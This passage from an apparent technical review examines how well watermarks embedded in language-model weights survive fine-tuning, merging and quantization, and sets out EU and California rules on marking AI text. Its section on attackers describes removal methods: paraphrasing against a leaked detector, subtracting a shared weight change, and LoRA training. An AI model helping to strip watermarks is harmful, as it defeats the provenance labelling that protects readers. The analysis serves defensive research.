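Scharff and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before merging, the detector caught 98.0% of English texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 98.7% for ordinary distillation. On maths answers, it caught 96.4%, compared with 95.8% for ordinary distillation. Better detection before merging therefore can't explain the better results afterwards. This is good evidence that training can change how quickly a watermark disappears under a particular modification.

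The tests included merges that people make in practice, such as combining a version fine-tuned on German with one fine-tuned on mathematics. With SLERP, a common method that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, Scharff and colleagues report a true positive rate up to 51 points higher than the baselines, and 25 points higher on average. The watermark was always easier to detect in the merged German and maths model than in either parent, which was not consistently the case with ordinary distillation.

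Merging fine-tuned models can undo some of the damage fine-tuning does to a watermark if all the models descend from the same watermarked one. This is probably because averaging shrinks the changes unique to each model but preserves what they share, including the watermark.

The method's success against merging doesn't imply that it will resist LoRA. Merging with the original model moves the weights along a known path, which the developer can simulate during training. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of whatever data the user chooses, and the watermark still shows up as prediction error on that data, so training reduces it. In the experiments by Scharff and colleagues, fine-tuning alone still removed most detections in text on the training data's subject. Merging the model afterward restored some of those detections, but this doesn't help if the user never merges it.

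### WAPITI: adding the watermark after fine-tuning

A developer that fine-tunes its own models can avoid some of the damage by adding the watermark last. Chen and colleagues first tried three ways of combining distillation with fine-tuning on mathematics. They distilled a watermark into a maths model, fine-tuned a watermarked model on mathematics, and fine-tuned an ordinary model on watermarked solutions. All three left the models almost unable to solve GSM8K problems and the watermark barely detectable.

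Part of the problem was a shortage of data, since GSM8K has about 7,300 training examples and distillation needs roughly 320,000 samples. But the problem doesn't always occur. When Xue and colleagues distilled KGW into Llama 3 8B using web text, the model's accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 75.8%.

WAPITI instead distils the watermark into the base model once and copies the resulting weight change to each fine-tuned version:

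θ_new = θ_fine-tuned + λ(θ_watermarked base − θ_base)

The constant λ sets the watermark's strength. Chen and colleagues found that the weight changes from watermarking and fine-tuning are almost perpendicular, which probably explains why adding one barely disturbs the other. With λ = 1, accuracy on maths and general-knowledge questions was nearly the same as before.

Copying the KGW watermark from the watermarked Llama-2-7B base model to the three fine-tuned versions weakened it only slightly, with AUROC falling from 0.94 to 0.90–0.92. Aar's AUROC was lower, at 0.77–0.78. Neither watermark transferred well to a chat version of the smaller Pythia-1.4B, where the AUROC was 0.61. These results are averages over several settings of each watermark. Raising λ above 1 made KGW easier to detect but made the text worse.

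With this method, a developer can watermark many fine-tuned models using a single distillation run. But every model contains the same weight change, scaled by λ. Anyone who obtained the change could subtract it from all of them, and Chen and colleagues say the developer must keep it secret. It couldn't be kept secret for their own test models, because the original Llama 2 weights are public.

WAPITI doesn't protect a model from further fine-tuning by its users, although Chen and colleagues claim that it does. They trained WAPITI versions of the maths and question-answering models on OpenWebText for up to 1,000 steps, using Gu and colleagues' settings. By step 400, the watermark was much harder to detect, but the models had become much worse at their specialised tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't remove the watermark without ruining the model.

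This conclusion needs a control that the paper doesn't report: an unwatermarked version of the model given the same training. A maths model trained on general web pages may forget mathematics whether or not it has a watermark. If the unwatermarked version lost just as much accuracy, the watermark would not be responsible. The paper's finding that the two weight changes are almost perpendicular also makes it less likely that the watermark and the maths ability depend on each other. An attacker could also include maths problems in the training data to preserve the skill, which the experiment didn't test.

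### Improving the detector

A better detector might find a watermark that fine-tuning has weakened, although it can't slow the decay. It would also work on models that a developer has already released. OpenStamp's LLR detector found older watermarks more reliably than those watermarks' own detectors did, but Bakshi and colleagues rescored only text generated before fine-tuning, so the gain after LoRA is unknown.

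Part of the log-likelihood ratio's advantage on OpenStamp's text comes from allowing for several active green lists at once. When Bakshi and colleagues kept the likelihood ratio but assumed that only the most active list applied at each position, the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 100% to 82%.

Switching to the LLR for distilled KGW would give up the p-value that comes with counting green tokens. The LLR also reflects everything the student learned during distillation, not just the green lists, so its false positive rate would need checking on many kinds of writing.

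A developer with a copy of the fine-tuned model could also adapt the detector to it. Xue and colleagues did this with OpenMark by retraining the scoring network on a model fine-tuned on maths for 1,500 steps. At a 1% FPR, the TPR rose from 17% to 29%, far below the 92% before fine-tuning. For an equal merge, it rose from 28% to 34%. Most of the watermark had therefore faded, rather than changing into a pattern that the old network couldn't recognise.

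This test covers only one type of detector. The LLR looks more promising, because Shekhar and colleagues found that OpenStamp's AUROC stayed above 0.9 after LoRA fine-tuning.

### Attackers who know the defence

The fine-tuning tests of these methods mostly simulate users who train a model without trying to defeat its particular watermark. In a few experiments the attacker knew more, but those experiments tested attacks other than fine-tuning.

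Xue and colleagues gave an attacker access to OpenMark's private detector. The attacker generated eight rewrites of each passage and kept the one with the lowest detector score, which reduced the true positive rate to 3% at a 1% false positive rate. The rate was 32% after a single paraphrase made without access to the detector. This experiment tested whether the watermark survives edits to the text, not whether it survives fine-tuning, but it shows how much the watermark depends on keeping the detector private.

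In one of two attacks on OpenStamp's design, Bakshi and colleagues discarded the watermarked output layer and trained a new one from scratch. After 800 million tokens of training, the model's text had a perplexity of 352, compared with 15.1 before the attack. Replacing the layer therefore takes a lot of training, but an attacker can weaken the watermark without replacing it. Shekhar and colleagues did so with about 2 million tokens of LoRA training, and the model became better at predicting ordinary text.

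In the other attack, Bakshi and colleagues tried to reconstruct how OpenStamp assigns contexts to green lists. Even with the correct number of lists, groupings made with a different dataset and random seed had an agreement of only 0.37 with the originals, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This mismatch makes the secret lists harder to work out, but an attacker who fine-tunes on ordinary text doesn't need them.

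An attacker who knows which defense was used could adapt the published fine-tuning runs to it. They could fine-tune a model protected by Merge-Adversarial Training without merging it. If the watermark starts out strong, they could train for longer or raise the learning rate, checking only that the model still performs well. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that no watermark in the weights can survive unlimited changes, because a user can overwrite all of the weights.

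## Evidence from released models and marking rules

In the durability tests described so far, researchers embedded a watermark and then modified the model themselves. These tests don't measure how many watermarks survive in models that ordinary users download and change.

### Modified models in circulation

Gloaguen and colleagues cite a count of almost 200,000 models hosted on Hugging Face in early 2025. The count doesn't separate fine-tuned models from others, or LoRA from full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how many models LoRA had changed then, let alone now.

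Hugging Face lets uploaders label a model as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version of another. Counting these labels would give a better estimate, though it would miss unlabelled uploads and private models. It also wouldn't measure how much text each model generates, and a single fine-tuned model behind a popular app could produce more than thousands of hobby projects.

There is only indirect evidence on whether major developers of open-weight models embed text watermarks in them. Gloaguen and colleagues cite Google's as the deployed text watermark, and it works at inference time. Bakshi and colleagues released OpenStamp in August 2026 partly to encourage developers to watermark models before release, which suggests that this was not yet standard practice. A developer could embed a watermark without announcing it, but outsiders might still notice, because distilled watermarks inherit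 the weaknesses that make some inference-time watermarks detectable without the key.

The four watermarked models and code released with OpenStamp could be useful for research because the models' original weights are public. Anyone can compare the original and watermarked weights, build the detector, and test any versions other people have made from the watermarked models.

Such a study would need to sample text from many user-modified models, both on general prompts and on the task each user trained for. It would show whether the laboratory settings are typical. Most of the tests used a few well-known datasets and low learning rates, and usually applied one modification at a time. A real user might fine-tune with LoRA at a much higher learning rate, merge the result with someone else's model and then quantize it. Without such evidence, nobody can reliably estimate how much of a released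 model's text still carries its watermark.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

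The law doesn't prescribe a technique. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list watermarks, metadata, logging and fingerprints among the options. Metadata is less useful for plain text because it disappears when someone copies the words into another document. The guidelines exempt source code, where embedded watermarks also tend to be weakest. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

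The guidelines state that Article 50 applies to systems. A chatbot is a system, and the weights it runs on are a model. An open-source licence does not exempt a system, but someone who releases only a component, such as an open-weight model, has no marking duty under this article. The Commission does encourage model developers to add marking that would help the companies building on their work.

A developer can therefore publish unwatermarked weights and still comply. If it also runs its own chatbot on those weights, it must mark the chatbot's output, but it can do so with an inference-time watermark, without changing the weights. General-purpose models that pose systemic risk are a partial exception. Their developers have a separate duty to reduce that risk, and under the guidelines, marking at the model level may be part of this work where appropriate.

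### The code of practice

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content, published on 10 June 2026. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that their measures are adequate.

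Early drafts of the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content came close to requiring embedded watermarks. The first draft suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The second draft still required signatories to apply marks at the model level, according to Conventus Law. The final version lets model developers join voluntarily and only encourages them to mark their models. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) calls this a significant change and notes that it matches the AI Act, which places the duty on systems. The question may return, because the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, will review the code at least every two years, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

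The law firm Freshfields reports that the final code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Many of the durability tests used texts of exactly 200 tokens, so they measured detection near the shortest length the code covers. The 64-token texts in Shekhar and colleagues' LoRA test would not need a watermark.

The rules on detection could cause more trouble for embedded watermarks. The European Commission wants providers to use standardised detectors that anyone can run, ideally on their own device. But the detectors for OpenStamp, GaussMark and MarkTune depend on private weights, so outsiders can use them only as an online service. Until suitable standards exist, the guidelines allow providers to use their own detectors, provided that those detectors work with other providers' tools. According to the law firm PLMJ, the final code treats watermark detection in free-form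 text as less reliable and allows only specialists to access it.

### Who is responsible after fine-tuning

A company that trains an existing AI system on new data and offers the result under its own name becomes the provider of a new system and has to mark its output. The European Commission's guidelines use almost exactly this example. The first provider remains responsible for the original system. A company that builds a chatbot from bare model weights is likewise the provider of that chatbot.

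Someone who only uploads a LoRA adapter seems to be in a different position, because an adapter looks more like a component than a system. It can't generate text without the base model and the software that runs it. If a company then builds a public service from the adapter and the base model, that company has the marking duty.

The new provider can rely on a watermark that the original developer embedded, but must demonstrate that it meets the legal requirements. One of these is reliability, which the guidelines define as accurate detection across the variety of content that the system generates. A company that fine-tuned a model into a maths tutor would therefore need to test the watermark on maths answers, not just on news articles, where LoRA on mathematics damages it much less.

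Adding an inference-time watermark to the finished system would usually be simpler, and it would not depend on secrets held by the original developer.

### Do the rules require a watermark to survive fine-tuning?

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act probably doesn't require marking to survive fine-tuning. It requires marking to be robust, which the European Commission defines as accurate detection of the output of "the provider's AI system" despite common alterations and adversarial attacks. The definition doesn't mention changes to a model's weights. The most natural reading is that marking must survive edits to the output, since a fine-tuned model offered under another company's name counts as a new system with its own provider. A court could take a broader view, particularly if customers fine-tune a system that the provider still hosts.

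The requirement also applies only as far as technically feasible. Providers don't have to use technology that is not yet available, and under the guidelines the "state of the art" does not necessarily include experimental research. No published embedded watermark reliably survives ordinary fine-tuning, so it would be hard to argue that the law already requires one that does.

The code's rules against removing marks don't fill this gap. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, quotes signatories' commitment not to intentionally remove existing metadata from content that their systems take as input. That protects a label attached to a photograph, for example, but not a statistical pattern in a model's weights. Signatories must also prohibit users from removing or tampering with marks, according to Slaughter and May. This ban could apply to deliberate removal, but it is poorly suited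 to people who accidentally weaken a watermark while training on ordinary text.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but doesn't require watermarks in text. It applies to providers whose generative AI services are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly users or visitors. Since 2 August 2026, these providers have had to embed hidden disclosures, offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

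In one respect, though, California's law deals more directly with downloadable models than the EU's. From 1 January 2027, a website that offers model weights or source code to Californians must not knowingly provide a generative AI system that lacks the required disclosures, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A site could have to stop offering a modified image generator once it learns that the disclosures are gone. The rule shouldn't affect a model that only writes text, because the act requires no disclosures for text.

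The act also gives a provider 96 hours to revoke a licence after discovering that the licensee has removed the disclosure capability, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026), a summary on a legal information site. This remedy is limited in practice for open-weight models, since revoking a licence doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

### What a detection result shows

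Suppose that LoRA has weakened a watermark so that the detector catches half of the modified model's texts, at a 1% FPR. What a result means depends on how much of the text being checked comes from that model. The table shows what would happen on average if someone ran the detector on 10,000 texts:

| Share of texts from the model | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged text is from the model | Chance that an unflagged text is from the model |
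|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 50 | 98% | 34% |
| 10% | 500 | 90 | 85% | 5% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 5% | 0.05% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. But when few of the texts come from the model, wrongly flagging even a small share of the others produces more false flags than correct ones. When 1% of the texts come from the model, two out of three flags are false.

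A positive result is 50 times as likely for a text from the model as for any other text (50% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds that the model wrote the text by 50. A negative result is about half as likely for a text from the model (50% against 99%), so it only cuts the odds by about half. The figures in the bottom two rows of the last column are very low mainly because few of the texts came from the model.

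Before fine-tuning, the same detector might have caught 99% of the model's texts. A positive result would then have multiplied the odds that the model wrote a text by 99, and a negative result would have divided them by 99. After fine-tuning, a positive result is about half as informative and a negative result is almost useless. A developer can still use a weakened watermark to find some of its model's text, but not to rule out that the model wrote a particular text.

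Even a correct negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because another model could have written it. A correct positive result shows only that the text came from the watermarked model or a model derived from it, not who fine-tuned the model or who prompted it.

A stricter threshold makes positive results more convincing. If scores follow a bell curve, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the TPR from 50% to about 22%. If 1% of texts come from the model, the chance that a flagged text is one of them would rise from 34% to 69%. But the detector would miss more than three-quarters of the model's texts, which may be acceptable for a researcher looking for examples but not for a platform trying to label everything.

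These figures are reliable only if the FPR is correct for the texts being tested. This is a particular concern for OpenStamp's LLR detector, whose FPR varies with the source of the text. If the model had written a tenth of the texts and the true FPR for that kind of writing were 5% instead of 1%, the chance that the model wrote a flagged text would fall from 85% to 53%.

Checking several texts from one account can help. If 1% of accounts post only the model's text and the rest post none of it, two positive results from the same account would raise the probability that it posts the model's text from 1% to about 96%, as long as the detector's errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, since a person whose style triggers the detector once is more likely to trigger it again.

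A platform could also try to estimate how much of its text comes from the model. If the detector flagged 1.5% of all texts at a 1% FPR, a TPR of 50% would imply that about 1% of them came from the model. If users had fine-tuned their copies more heavily, reducing the TPR to 10%, the same flag rate would imply almost 6%.
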